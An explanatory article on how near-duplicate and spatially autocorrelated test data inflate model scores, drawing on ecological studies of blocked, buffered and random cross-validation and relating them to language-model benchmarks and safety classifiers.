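# Autocorrelated Test Data and Inflated Scores in AI Capability and Safety Evaluations

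## What a test score assumes about its data

To evaluate a machine-learning model, developers set aside some of their data, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the part they set aside. The score is the share of right answers or, if the model predicts a quantity, the usual size of its error. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this division into training and test sets the "one simple trick" behind machine learning.

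A test score is useful as a forecast of how a model will do on new cases, such as next year's patients or the question a user will type tomorrow, since the answers to the test items are already known. The forecast's accuracy depends on how the test data relate to the training data, to each other and to those new cases. Ecologists learned to worry about these relationships when they mapped such things as forest biomass from clustered field plots. Evaluators of large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text) have a similar concern.

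### From held-out data to new cases

Interpreting a test score is like interpreting an opinion poll. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand picked at random, because the average over a random sample tends to be close to the average over the whole electorate. In a model test, the test set is the sample, and the target population, which is the full set of cases we want to learn about, corresponds to the electorate.

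Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as an average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ a test input, yᵢ its right answer, ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction and n the number of test items. We want to know R(f), the expected penalty on a new case from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for treating R̂(f) as an estimate of R(f). The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The test items must be independent draws from a single distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). There must also be enough items for the average to stabilize.

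Two things are independent if learning one doesn't help you guess the other. Training data should help with test data by teaching the model the general pattern that links inputs to answers, and independence means that it helps in no other way. If a test question also appears in the training set with its answer, the model can get it right by looking it up, and we then learn nothing about whether it can work out the next question.

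The easiest way to get a test set is a random split, which assigns data points to training or testing by chance, regardless of which points are close to each other. A common rule of thumb is to use about two thirds of the data for training, according to Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*. When data are scarce, researchers often prefer cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten "folds", train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until every fold has been the test set once, and average the ten scores. Each point is then used for both training and testing, but never for both in the same round.

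Ordinary cross-validation assigns points to folds at random. This makes the folds resemble each other, which is appropriate for an i.i.d. sample, but it doesn't keep related points together. Two photographs of one person, or two patients from one hospital, can easily be split between the training and test sets.

### The house next door

Neighbouring houses tend to sell for similar prices because they share a school, a bus route and the noise from the same road, so the price of one can be used to guess the price of the other. This is an example of autocorrelation, the tendency of data points that are close together in space, time or kind to have similar values. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2020) describes how points in geographic data depend on each other more strongly the closer they lie.

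This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on a test. All the houses in a region are the same size, and their prices differ for only two reasons. Each neighbourhood has its own premium or discount, with a standard deviation of £50,000 across neighbourhoods, and each house has quirks that shift its price, with a standard deviation of £20,000. A very simple model predicts that any house will sell for the same price as the nearest house in its training data.

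After a random split, nearly every test house has a training house in its own neighbourhood. The two share the same premium, which cancels out, so only their individual quirks contribute to the error. The typical (root-mean-square) error is √(20² + 20²), or about £28,000. In a town where the model has no sales data, the test house and the training house have unrelated premiums, which add to the error and raise it to √(20² + 20² + 50² + 50²), or about £76,000.

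The £28,000 figure is right for an estate agent who will keep pricing houses in streets where she has already sold some, but it greatly overstates the accuracy to expect from one who is about to open a branch somewhere new.

*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) proves more generally that cross-validation gives the right error on average whenever a held-out fold has the same statistical relation to the remaining data as new cases will have to the training data. The expected error depends only on the joint distribution of the training data and the test case, so if that distribution is the same in testing as in use, the expected error is too. Correlation within a dataset therefore biases the score only when the test has more or less of it than the model will encounter in use.

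For squared error the theory also gives the size of the gap. In the form used by Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, who extended the result to classification, it is:

error in use − error in testing = 2 × [Cov(prediction, truth) in testing − Cov(prediction, truth) in use]

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. For the lazy house model, with prices in thousands of pounds, it is 50² = 2,500 under a random split, because the guess and the true price share a premium. In the new town it is zero. Twice the difference between these covariances is 5,000, which equals the difference between the squared errors, 800 under the random split and 5,800 in the new town.

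Whether a split is good depends on where the model will be used. Hornung and colleagues' unifying principle is that the test data should reflect the new observations the model will be applied to. For a map, the target population is every location the map covers. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) argue in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that whether a splitting method is suitable depends on where those locations lie relative to the training points.

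### Corpora, benchmarks and guards

A large language model learns from a training corpus made up of vast numbers of web pages, books and computer code, followed by smaller collections of worked questions, model answers and graded replies. It is usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers, which comes from another source rather than from a random sample of the corpus held back before training. Many benchmarks are public, and people copy, translate and discuss them online, where the next corpus may pick them up. Any separation between training and test data comes from filtering after the data has been collected.

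Outsiders can check that training and test data are separate only if the developer publishes the training corpus, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its model Olmo 3. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) write in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that "True hold-out has never been tried". They mean a strict separation of training and test sets that someone has verified on open data. Exact copies of test questions are easy to find, but a corpus can also contain what they call semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from which a model can still learn to solve the test question.

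Mathematics and programming benchmarks measure capability, or what a model can do, while a refusal benchmark measures one aspect of safety. A refusal benchmark is a list of requests that a model ought to turn down, such as a request to write a racist tweet. A human or, more often now, another language model marks each reply as a refusal or a fulfilment. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. The score is the share of requests that the model fulfils, so lower is safer. A developer who has trained a model to refuse has normally shown it many similar requests, so closeness to training data may be a concern here too.

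Companies also guard the main model with a second, usually smaller one, a classifier that labels the user's prompt, and often the reply, as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that another, WildGuard, was trained on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs with labels in 13 risk categories. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

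The guard is the closest of these cases to the ecologist's. It has a labelled training set of manageable size and a test set with the same kind of labels, and both may well come from the same collection.

### Two kinds of nearness

Two items are near-duplicates if one differs from the other only in wording or detail. Near-duplicates can cause problems in two places, and people discussing benchmarks often don't distinguish between the two.

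Similarity between the training data and the test items (training–test nearness) can raise a score, because the training data more or less contains some of the answers. Similarity among the items of one test (test–test nearness) changes how much each kind of question counts toward the average and makes the average look more certain than it is.

The house model was an example of training–test nearness. A benchmark of ten questions has test–test nearness if one question appears in six different wordings and the other four are unrelated. A model that can answer only the repeated question scores 60% on the benchmark, but 20% if each distinct question is counted once. A model that can answer only the other four scores 40% on the benchmark and 80% on the distinct questions, so repetition can raise or lower a score. In both cases, a margin of error that treats the ten answers as independent is wrong,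 because it assumes about twice as many independent answers as there are.

Such groups are not always a mistake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the examples of reading tests that ask several questions about each passage and multilingual tests that ask the same question in many languages. He treats benchmark questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen "super-population". On that view, the designer of a reading test draws passages at random, and the questions about each passage enter the test as a group.

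Training–test nearness violates Freiesleben and Zezulka's condition that the test data be independent of the model, and test–test nearness violates their condition that the items be independent of each other. A benchmark can easily have one fault without the other. Removing training data would not help with fifty variations on a puzzle that no corpus has ever contained, and a more careful margin of error would not help with fifty quite different puzzles that have all been on the web for years. The two faults are easy to confuse because a random split of clustered data produces both, placing the test houses next to training houses and next to one another.

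Similarity between training and test data is also hard to notice from the scores alone. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical programming benchmark whose author took the questions from a popular tutorial site. The top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The benchmark is measuring memory for particular solutions, but the ranking barely changes when the test is repeated, and the benchmark passes every check of internal consistency.

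### Which new cases?

Whether either kind of nearness is a fault depends on the target population, which people evaluating language models rarely state. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two things a benchmark result can measure. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all potential items similar to those. Test–test nearness is harmless if we only want benchmark accuracy, because the test set is then the whole population. Most readers of a leaderboard want generalized accuracy, which depends on whether "similar" means similar in topic, in difficulty, or in having circulated on the internet for ten years.

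A benchmark of stock textbook exercises predicts a model's performance as a homework helper quite well if users mostly type in such exercises. Copies of these exercises are all over the web, and the model has probably trained on many of them. This doesn't make the score misleading for this job, because the users' questions are as close to the training data as the test questions are. A laboratory that wants the same model to solve problems nobody has written down yet should expect it to perform worse than its benchmark score.

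Safety scores have the same ambiguity, and a further one about whether to average at all. If the people who misuse a model mostly paste in prompts they found on a forum, a refusal benchmark full of repeated prompts may represent their requests fairly well. If the concern is a person who keeps rephrasing until something works, the cases that matter are the ones far from anything in the safety training. An average over familiar requests is weak evidence about those cases, and it isn't obvious that any average is the right summary for this concern.

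Once the target population is defined, it is an empirical question whether near-duplicates inflate the capability and safety scores that developers report for language models, and by how much. The practical question is which of the ecologists' remedies also work for language models. Ecologists hold out whole groups of related data together, or remove training data within a set distance of each test point. Both remedies require measuring the distance between two points, which is easy on a map.

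## How nearby data inflated accuracy in ecology

Crews estimate a forest's aboveground biomass, the tonnes of living wood per hectare, by measuring tree trunks. This is slow, so they measure only small plots and leave most of the forest unmeasured. To map the rest, ecologists train a model on the measured plots to predict biomass from data that satellites and weather stations record everywhere, such as rainfall, altitude and canopy colour. They have usually tested the map by randomly splitting the measured plots into training and test sets.

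### How a model copies its neighbours

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, are a popular model for this job. Each tree splits the training plots into small groups by applying successive thresholds to the predictors, such as rainfall above 1,600 mm and then altitude below 400 m. The tree's prediction for a new place is the average biomass of the group whose thresholds that place meets.

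Climate and terrain change gradually across a landscape, so plots with the same rainfall, altitude and dry-season length are mostly in the same district. A few dozen such predictors together indicate roughly where a plot is, even though the decision tree isn't given its coordinates.

Suppose one valley has unusually heavy forest because nobody has logged it for a century, and none of the predictors records logging. The model's decision trees will still group the valley's plots together, since their climate and terrain match, and the group's average biomass will be high. If a random split sets aside one of these plots for testing, its neighbours stay in the training data. The model places the test plot in their group and correctly predicts a high biomass. This raises the score, although the model has learned only that this valley's forest is heavy, not how rainfall and altitude affect biomass.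 In a logged valley with the same climate a thousand kilometres away, its prediction would be much too high.

Predicting values from nearby measurements is a respectable technique, which geostatisticians use deliberately in a method called kriging. It works well wherever there are measurements close by. But it is a mistake to report a score obtained near the measured plots as the accuracy of a map that mostly covers areas far from any of them.

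### How far the likeness reaches

The standard tool for finding out how far apart two points must be before they stop resembling each other is the semivariogram. Take all the pairs of points that lie about a distance d apart, square the difference between the two values in each pair, average the squares and halve the result:

γ(d) = ½ · average of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs about d apart

Here z is the measured value. Few pairs are exactly d apart, so the analyst allows some tolerance. In an illustration, Pohjankukka and colleagues count pairs 9 to 11 metres apart as 10 metres apart.

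The curve of γ against distance starts low, because close neighbours differ little, and climbs until it levels off at a height called the sill. The halving makes the sill equal to the ordinary variance of the data, so two points that far apart differ as much as two picked at random. The distance at which the curve levels off is the autocorrelation range. For the invented house prices of the previous section, with prices in thousands of pounds, γ is 400 for two houses in the same neighbourhood and 2,900 for two in different neighbourhoods, so the sill is 2,900 and the range is about the width of a neighbourhood.

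The range has a direct bearing on test scores. Imagine a region where the correlation between the biomass at two places d kilometres apart is exp(−d/100), and where no climate or satellite variable has any connection with biomass at all. A model knows the biomass at a single training plot and has to predict it at a test plot d kilometres away. The best straight-line guess starts from the regional average and moves towards the neighbour's value by a fraction equal to the correlation. The share of the variation that these guesses explain, R², is the square of the correlation:

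R² = exp(−2d/100)

| Distance to the training plot | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 25 km | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 50 km | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 100 km | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 300 km | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Correlation of this form never quite reaches zero, so by convention the range is the distance at which γ has completed 95% of its rise, about 300 km here. Even a model that uses no information about what determines forest biomass can score well on a random split. If the survey plots come in clusters with 5 km between neighbours, its R² is about 0.90, and a reader would think the map was excellent. In an unsurveyed area 100 km from the nearest plot, the same model's R² is 0.14.

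### Forest biomass in central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) set out to explain why two reference maps of tropical forest carbon disagreed badly, even though both were based on models with high reported accuracy. The maps, which other scientists had used to estimate greenhouse gas emissions, showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa.

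To find out whether the validation was at fault, Ploton and colleagues repeated the usual procedure on an unusually large set of ground measurements, taken from forest inventories of 113 logging concessions in five central African countries. The inventories covered 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. The team averaged the plots into 59,857 pixels, each one kilometre square, and dropped those with patchy tree cover, too few plots, or recent clearing or fire, which left 28,225 for the modelling. Their random forest used 36 predictors, of which nine were satellite measurements of reflected light and 27 described climate, terrain and soil. Biomass was spatially correlated up to about 120 km, and the predictors up to roughly 250 to 500 km, the distances at which their semivariograms levelled off.

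Ordinary cross-validation with ten random folds gave an R² of 0.53 and a typical (root-mean-square) error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19%. Judged by this test alone, satellite and climate data appeared to predict the biomass of dense tropical forest to within about a fifth.

The team then sorted the pixels into 44 geographical clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one whole cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes. A null model that always predicts the average of the training pixels had an error of 82 tonnes, so the 36 predictors together reduced the error by about 5%.

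Even an R² of 0.14 was too high, because a pixel on the edge of a held-out cluster can have training pixels just across the boundary. In a second test, the team took 1,000 randomly chosen test pixels and, for each one, deleted every training pixel within a given radius and retrained the model. They did this for radii from 0 to 150 km in steps of 10 km. The average R² was 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km, where the error levelled off at that of the null model.

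The curve starts much lower than the one in the invented example. One likely reason is that the crews measured only about two hectares in each 100-hectare pixel, so much of the variation was local noise that neighbouring pixels did not share. The curve falls to zero near the autocorrelation range, which is what copying would produce.

Deleting all training data within 100 km of a test pixel might also delete the only examples of that pixel's climate, and the model would then fail because it was extrapolating to unfamiliar conditions. To guard against this, Ploton and colleagues checked each test pixel against the training data left after the largest deletion, and replaced the pixel if its climate, terrain or reflectance fell outside the range of the remaining values.

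They also trained a second random forest only on latitude and longitude, and it did about as well as the first at every radius. Equal scores don't prove that two models work in the same way, so the team also trained a model to predict a pixel's coordinates from the 36 predictors. With only 500 training pixels, it located them to within about 25 km. The predictors therefore reveal a pixel's approximate location, and its biomass is still fairly easy to guess from neighbours 25 km away. If the first model had learned a genuine relationship between canopy colour and biomass, it would still have predicted well after the neighbours were removed, but it didn't. Such a relationship was also physically doubtful, because the satellite signal stops responding to extra biomass at around 100 tonnes per hectare and these forests average 296.

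The choice of model probably made the overfitting worse. Linear models, which are much less able to single out one district, showed less obvious overfitting on the same data.

Ploton and colleagues couldn't test the two reference maps directly because the underlying data had not been released. They also acknowledged that others might extract more information from the satellite images than they had. They claimed that the published maps were not necessarily wrong, but would be no better than kriging between the measured points. They could test a global map of nematode worms because its data were public. That map used 73 predictors and had a reported R² of 0.86 under random cross-validation, while a model using only the coordinates reached 0.80. The small difference gives very little reason to interpret the 73 predictors as the conditions the worms need.

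### Why the residuals looked clean

Statisticians have long known that spatial data cause problems, and they routinely check a model's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, for spatial patterns. If a model has missed something that varies from region to region, its residuals will be mostly positive in one region and mostly negative in the next. A semivariogram, which plots how much pairs of residuals differ against the distance between their locations, will show this pattern, and a flat one counts as a pass.

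The forest model passed. After random cross-validation its residuals had no spatial pattern left, although the model was useless 100 km from its data.

The house model from the previous section shows why a semivariogram of the residuals can miss inflated accuracy. After a random split, the neighbourhood premium cancels out of the errors, however large it is. In a new town, every error would contain a premium, so the errors would cluster by neighbourhood. The random split hides this clustering, which the semivariogram would otherwise detect. The check was meant for a different problem, in which correlated residuals make a regression's estimated coefficients look more precise than they are, and it detects that problem well.

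Telford and Birks (2005), in *The secret assumption of transfer functions*, had already encountered this problem in research on ancient seas. A transfer function estimates a past condition, such as sea surface temperature, from fossils. Researchers calibrate it on modern samples of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, from places where they know the temperature. On North Atlantic samples, two flexible methods, a neural network and the modern analogue technique, did better in cross-validation than simpler models in which each species has one preferred temperature. The modern analogue technique finds the modern samples with the most similar mix of species and averages their temperatures.

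When Telford and Birks tried the methods on the South Atlantic, the advantage disappeared and all of them predicted about equally well. In the North Atlantic, the modern analogue technique had also left little spatial structure in its residuals, unlike the simpler models. Telford and Birks took this as evidence against the technique, although the routine check would count it in the technique's favour. Other features of the sea also vary from place to place and affect which species live there, and they argued that the technique had used this extra spatial structure to recognise where a sample came from.

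Telford and Birks proposed a stricter check in a later paper, *Evaluation of transfer functions in spatially structured environments* (2009), which used simulated environments with spatial autocorrelation as a null model. If a transfer function predicts an invented, spatially smooth variable as well as it predicts the real one, its score provides no information about the real one. Some then-recent transfer functions failed this check and had no predictive power.

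### How large the inflation is elsewhere

Forest biomass may be an extreme case, because the predictors there had almost no predictive power. Results from other subjects vary more.

Much of the evidence concerns species distribution models, which use climate and soil to predict where a plant or animal lives. Ecologists often score them by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random site where the species is present above a random site where it is absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Cross-validation of species distribution models* (Hijmans, 2012) compared two widely used methods, MaxEnt and Bioclim, with a null model that used only each site's distance from the training sites. The null model beat MaxEnt for 45% of species and Bioclim for 67%.

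In *Testing the Predictive Performance of Distribution Models*, Bahn and McGill (2013) varied the test instead of the model. Using 79 species from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, they scored models on their own training data, on a random held-out set, and on two kinds of held-out set separated in space. Measured accuracy fell as the test data became more independent of the training data. A random split inflated the score even when observers had collected each record separately, because it left test sites close to training sites. Roberts et al. (2017) warned of the same problem in data structured by time, hierarchy or evolutionary descent.

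Accuracy might drop simply because removing nearby data leaves the model with less to learn from. Pohjankukka and colleagues tested for this in Finland, where forestry companies need to know whether the ground can bear a heavy harvester. Their model predicted each point from the nine training points with the most similar terrain, vegetation and other measurements. They scored it after removing all training points within a certain radius of the test data, and again after removing the same number of points at random. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the nearby points but barely changed when they removed points at random.

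Their largest gap came from a survey of damage to forest tracks, where ordinary cross-validation was up to 40% more optimistic than the version with nearby points removed. The dataset had 11,795 points along about 36 km of track, or about one every three metres, so a random split would have left nearly every test point within a few metres of a training point. In their data on how fast water drains through soil in Lapland, accuracy fell steeply once the nearest training point was 40 to 50 metres away.

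Pohjankukka and colleagues also checked whether accuracy at a given distance in one area predicts accuracy in another. They divided a 144-square-kilometre site into nine parts and compared every pair. For each distance, they used the model's score on the first part as the forecast, after removing all training data closer than that to the test point. They then sampled the second part on a grid that left no spot farther than that distance from a measurement, and recorded the model's actual accuracy there. The forecasts were too pessimistic below 150 metres, almost unbiased between 150 and 340 metres, and too optimistic from 340 to 400 metres. The method itself causes some pessimism, because the forecast assumes every point is at least the given distance from the training data, while every point in the sampled area is at most that far away.

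*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev, 2025) compared cross-validation scores with scores on data from a different period. The models predicted where the field gentian, a small flowering plant, grows in Norway and Sweden. They were trained and cross-validated on records from 2003 to 2018, then tested on records from 1994 to 2002. Across four tree-based methods with 120 settings each, the AUC from random cross-validation differed from the final test AUC by 0.11 on average. The difference was 0.03 when cross-validation used blocks of 422 km, about the autocorrelation range of the predictors. In an expanded comparison that added a migratory fish, random cross-validation overstated AUC by up to 0.16, about a third of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

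Some of that gap may come from changes in climate and recording habits between decades rather than from nearness in space. The gentian data still show that inflation can affect the choice between models as well as the headline score. For gradient boosting, one of the four methods, the settings that scored best in random cross-validation mostly did best in the final test too, with a correlation of 0.86. For LightGBM, a close relative, the correlation was −0.50, so a researcher choosing by the random cross-validation score would have tended to pick worse settings.

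None of these results provides a standard correction to subtract from a random-split score. The inflation depends on how much of the model's accuracy comes from nearby training points, and on how much farther from those points it will predict when it is used. Bahn and McGill recommend spatially independent tests for models that will predict into new regions or climates, which they think covers most applications. Their recommendation is not aimed at maps that fill gaps inside a well-surveyed region, and Wadoux et al. (2021) argue that validating a map requires no allowance for spatial autocorrelation.

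## Blocked and buffered validation, and when they mislead

A random split doesn't control how far test points lie from the training data. Ecologists who want to control that distance either hold out whole groups of related data for testing (blocked validation) or remove the training data around each test point (buffered validation). *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) recommends blocking for any dataset in which some points are related, even when a model's residuals show no visible correlation. Critics object that these tests often use points much farther from the training data than those the model will encounter in use, so a good model gets a bad score.

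### Holding out groups and clearing buffers

Blocked validation is cross-validation in which the analyst groups related data points into blocks and assigns whole blocks, rather than individual points, to folds. How to form the blocks depends on what makes points alike and on what the model will have to predict.

| Blocks by | How the analyst forms them | New cases they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Lay a grid over the map, cluster the coordinates, or use natural units such as river catchments | Places without any measurements |
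| Time | Cut the record into consecutive stretches, each about as long as the period to predict | Other periods |
| Individual or group | Put all the records of one animal, or of one herd, into one block | Animals or herds that nobody has tracked |
| Evolutionary relatedness | Cut the family tree at a fixed depth and make each branch a block | Species from other branches |
| Predictor values | Cluster the data by climate, terrain or other inputs, wherever the points lie | Conditions unlike those in the training data |

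Blocking by predictor values tests how well a model extrapolates. An ecologist predicting where a tree species will grow in a warmer climate can hold out the warmest sites and test the model on them. Such blocking does little to separate neighbouring sites, because two plots on one hillside can differ enough in climate to land in different blocks.

Buffered validation usually tests one point at a time. The analyst picks a point, removes it and every other point within a chosen radius, trains a model on the rest and predicts the chosen point. The analyst then restores the removed points and repeats the process for the next point, so a dataset of 5,000 points needs 5,000 models. The radius can be a physical distance or, for species, a distance on the family tree. Analysts can also combine blocking and buffering by holding out a block and leaving a strip around it out of the training data.

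### How far is far enough

The autocorrelation range is the natural distance to start from. The tutorial *3. Block cross-validation for species distribution modelling*, for the R package blockCV, shows the usual routine on 500 records of a simulated species in Australia, with an estimated autocorrelation range of 362 km. The code lays blocks 360 km wide over the continent and tries 50 random ways of assigning them to five folds to find one that spreads the records evenly.

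Which range to use is less obvious, because the outcome, the predictors and the model's residuals each have their own. Roberts and colleagues treat the residual range as the minimum, because blocking has to deal with the similarity between neighbours that the model has not explained. But a flexible model can fit spatial patterns that would otherwise remain in its residuals, as the forest biomass model did, and the residual range is then too short. They therefore start with the raw data and advise blocks larger than the residual range, though they admit that a modeller is unlikely to know how much larger. The Australian example uses the range of the species records, which the tutorial describes as only an exploratory proxy for the residual range.

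Larger blocks also leave less data for training, and they can remove a whole kind of environment along with the neighbours. If the northern third of a continent is one block, a model is tested on cold sites there without having been trained on any. Its errors will be larger for a reason unrelated to autocorrelation, and they will overstate the error to expect from a model that will only be used in familiar climates.

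Roberts and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this. Blocks should be no larger than necessary, and they can be narrower in directions where similarity falls faster. If temperature changes from north to south, blocks that are long from north to south and narrow from east to west may work. When there are more blocks than folds, assigning them in a checkerboard pattern gives every fold some of each environment.

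Sometimes no block size works. If autocorrelation reaches across more than half of the study region, no division of the region gives independent parts. If the tracked animals all move as one herd, we can't learn how well the model predicts another herd's movements, however many position records we collect.

### Tests against a known error

A blocked test nearly always gives a lower score than a random split, but this doesn't show that the lower score is more accurate. Roberts and colleagues noted that few earlier studies had checked whether it was, so they ran simulations in which they could compute the true error.

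They generated 100 artificial landscapes, each a 50-by-50 grid of cells. In every cell, the abundance of an imaginary species depended on four spatially smooth environmental variables, with interactions, limits and a disease that wiped the species out in some places. They trained a random forest on one landscape and used it to predict the other 99, which followed the same rules but were otherwise unrelated. They took the average error on those 99 as the true error and tested how well each validation method estimated it from the first landscape alone.

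Random splits greatly underestimated the true error. Blocked and buffered splits came far closer to it, especially when the test cells were limited to environments that also occurred in the training data. The residuals were autocorrelated up to about 10 cells. A buffer of that radius was enough, but blocks had to be substantially wider.

Geometry explains much of the difference. In a block of 10 by 10 cells surrounded by training cells, 36 of the 100 cells are right next to training data. The average cell is only 2.2 cells from the nearest training cell, and in a block of 20 by 20 the average is only about 3.9. A buffer with a radius of 10 cells keeps training data at least 10 cells from every test cell. By this reasoning, the 360 km blocks in the Australian example are probably too small for a range of 362 km.

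Roberts and colleagues also tried blocking on tracking data from 43 female elk in Alberta. Their model used landscape features to predict which places an elk would choose, and its score was the correlation between the predicted ranking of places and how much the elk used them. The model seemed outstanding when they spread each elk's position records randomly over five folds. When they kept all of an elk's records in the same fold, the score was lower on average and varied much more from fold to fold. The random folds inflated the score even though the model already included a separate baseline for each elk, the standard statistical allowance for repeated measurements of one individual.

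The team then also required elk in different folds to have home ranges that did not overlap, but the score fell no further. Elk that shared a range were apparently no more alike in their habits than any other two elk, so holding out individual animals was enough. Widening the groups until the score stops falling can also help with other data whose natural unit is in doubt.

Another simulation by Roberts and colleagues tested how well each method chooses between models. They simulated 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a three-parameter curve, plus some variation that close relatives shared. In each of 100 simulated datasets, each method chose among eight curves of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation, leave-one-out without a buffer, and ordinary regression with a standard selection criterion chose the right complexity in only 12–18% of runs, and tended to choose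 a curve that was too complex. Such a curve can bend to follow a cluster of related species, and this improves its score under a random split because the test species have relatives in the training set.

The best method, generalized least squares, was right in 60% of runs. It is a form of regression that takes the family tree into account, not a kind of cross-validation. The simulated variation fitted its assumptions exactly, which real data seldom do. Blocked and buffered validation also led to good choices, and they estimated the size of the error better than generalized least squares, which remained too optimistic. However, five-fold blocks and a buffer of twice the autocorrelation range both overestimated the error in some cases.

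A study of real records of Douglas-fir in western North America casts doubt on using the autocorrelation range to decide how wide a buffer needs to be. Residual autocorrelation had practically vanished by 220 km, but the model's accuracy kept falling as buffers widened to as much as 1,500 km. Unfamiliar climates seemed to explain only a little of the decline. Roberts and colleagues think it more likely that competitors, diseases and local adaptations differ between distant regions, which changes the relationship between climate and trees. In that case, the model has no single accuracy that holds at every distance, and each score has to be reported with how far from its data the model is predicting.

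### A wider comparison of settings

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, extended the simulated landscapes and tried many more combinations of block size and buffer. They counted how often each method's error estimate fell within the range that contained the middle 90% of the true errors. With random folds, this happened 2% of the time. The typical error estimate from random folds was around 0.44, while the true error averaged 0.715.

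Three kinds of spatial test did much better, each reaching about 60% with its best settings. The first held out square blocks, the second clusters of nearby points, and the third a disc of points around each location in turn. All three worked best with a buffer around the test set. With the best settings, the centre of the test set was 25–41% of the grid's width from the training data. The outcome's autocorrelation range averaged about 25% of that width. Dividing a landscape into only two blocks or clusters overstated the error, because it removed too much of the training data.

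Even at 60%, four in ten estimates missed the target range, and the simulated data were complete and evenly spaced. Clustering depended least on choosing the right settings. Across all the settings Mahoney and colleagues tried, it hit the target range 37% of the time, compared with 28% for square blocks, though they tested clustering on a narrower range of settings.

Mahoney and colleagues found that leave-one-out with a buffer almost never hit the target. It did so 7% of the time at best, with a buffer nearly half as wide as the landscape, whereas Roberts and colleagues had found that a buffer equal to the range was enough. The cause may be how Mahoney and colleagues averaged the errors. They describe cross-validation as calculating an error for each fold and averaging the results. When a fold contains a single point, its root-mean-square error is the absolute error at that point, so the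 average across folds is the mean absolute error. If the errors follow a bell curve, this is about 80% of the root-mean-square error. A perfect buffered test would then have given about 0.57 instead of 0.715, and the widest buffer gave 0.52. This would also explain why buffered leave-one-out, averaged over all buffer sizes, gave slightly smaller errors than random folds with no buffer. Pooling the predictions from all the folds and computing one score, as in the blockCV tutorial, avoids the problem.

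### The objection from map accuracy

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject both blocked and buffered validation for maps. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over every location it covers, and ran an experiment to see which validation method best estimates this error.

They treated a published map of forest biomass for a rectangle of 928 by 1,642 km in the Amazon basin as the truth, so they knew the biomass in every one-kilometre cell. They trained a random forest on 500 of these cells, using 28 predictors such as climate and soil, and predicted biomass for the whole rectangle. They could then calculate the true error of the predicted map and compare it with each method's estimate from the 500 training cells alone. They placed the training cells in three ways (evenly, at random or in clusters)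 and repeated this 500 times for each. For the spatial tests they followed the procedure of Ploton and colleagues, with an exclusion radius of 350 km, slightly more than the autocorrelation range.

Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were evenly or randomly placed. With clustered cells it overestimated accuracy, because every test cell had neighbours from its own cluster in the training data, while most of the map had no training cells nearby. The spatial methods underestimated accuracy with all three arrangements, and buffered leave-one-out did so severely. Even with clustered cells, random cross-validation gave estimates closer to the true accuracy than the spatial methods did.

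The buffered test did so badly because it measured how well the model predicts with no data within 350 km, which almost never happens on this map. If 500 cells lie at random in a region of that size, a typical location is only about 28 km from the nearest cell.

Wadoux and colleagues argue that the approach also has a deeper problem, because its two aims conflict. It tries to separate the test data from the training data without making the model extrapolate. But environments change gradually across a landscape, so greater separation generally means less familiar conditions. They see no proper solution and recommend a different kind of test.

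### Testing by lottery

Their alternative is probability sampling. Once the map is finished, the researchers choose new test locations at random, giving every location a known, nonzero chance of being picked. They visit those locations, measure the biomass and compare it with the map. If every location has the same chance, the average squared error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole map. If some locations are twice as likely to be picked as others, their squared errors get half the weight.

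Drawing test points at random works like an opinion poll and requires no assumption about autocorrelation. Some test points will fall close to training plots, as they should, in proportion to the share of the map that is close to them. The independence comes from the random draw, not from the distance between points. In the Amazon experiment, estimates from 500 freshly drawn cells were unbiased and varied little, however the training cells had been placed.

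A random split of the existing data is different because it selects only from places that someone has already measured. It therefore represents the map only if those places do, which is why it worked for evenly spread training cells and failed for clustered ones.

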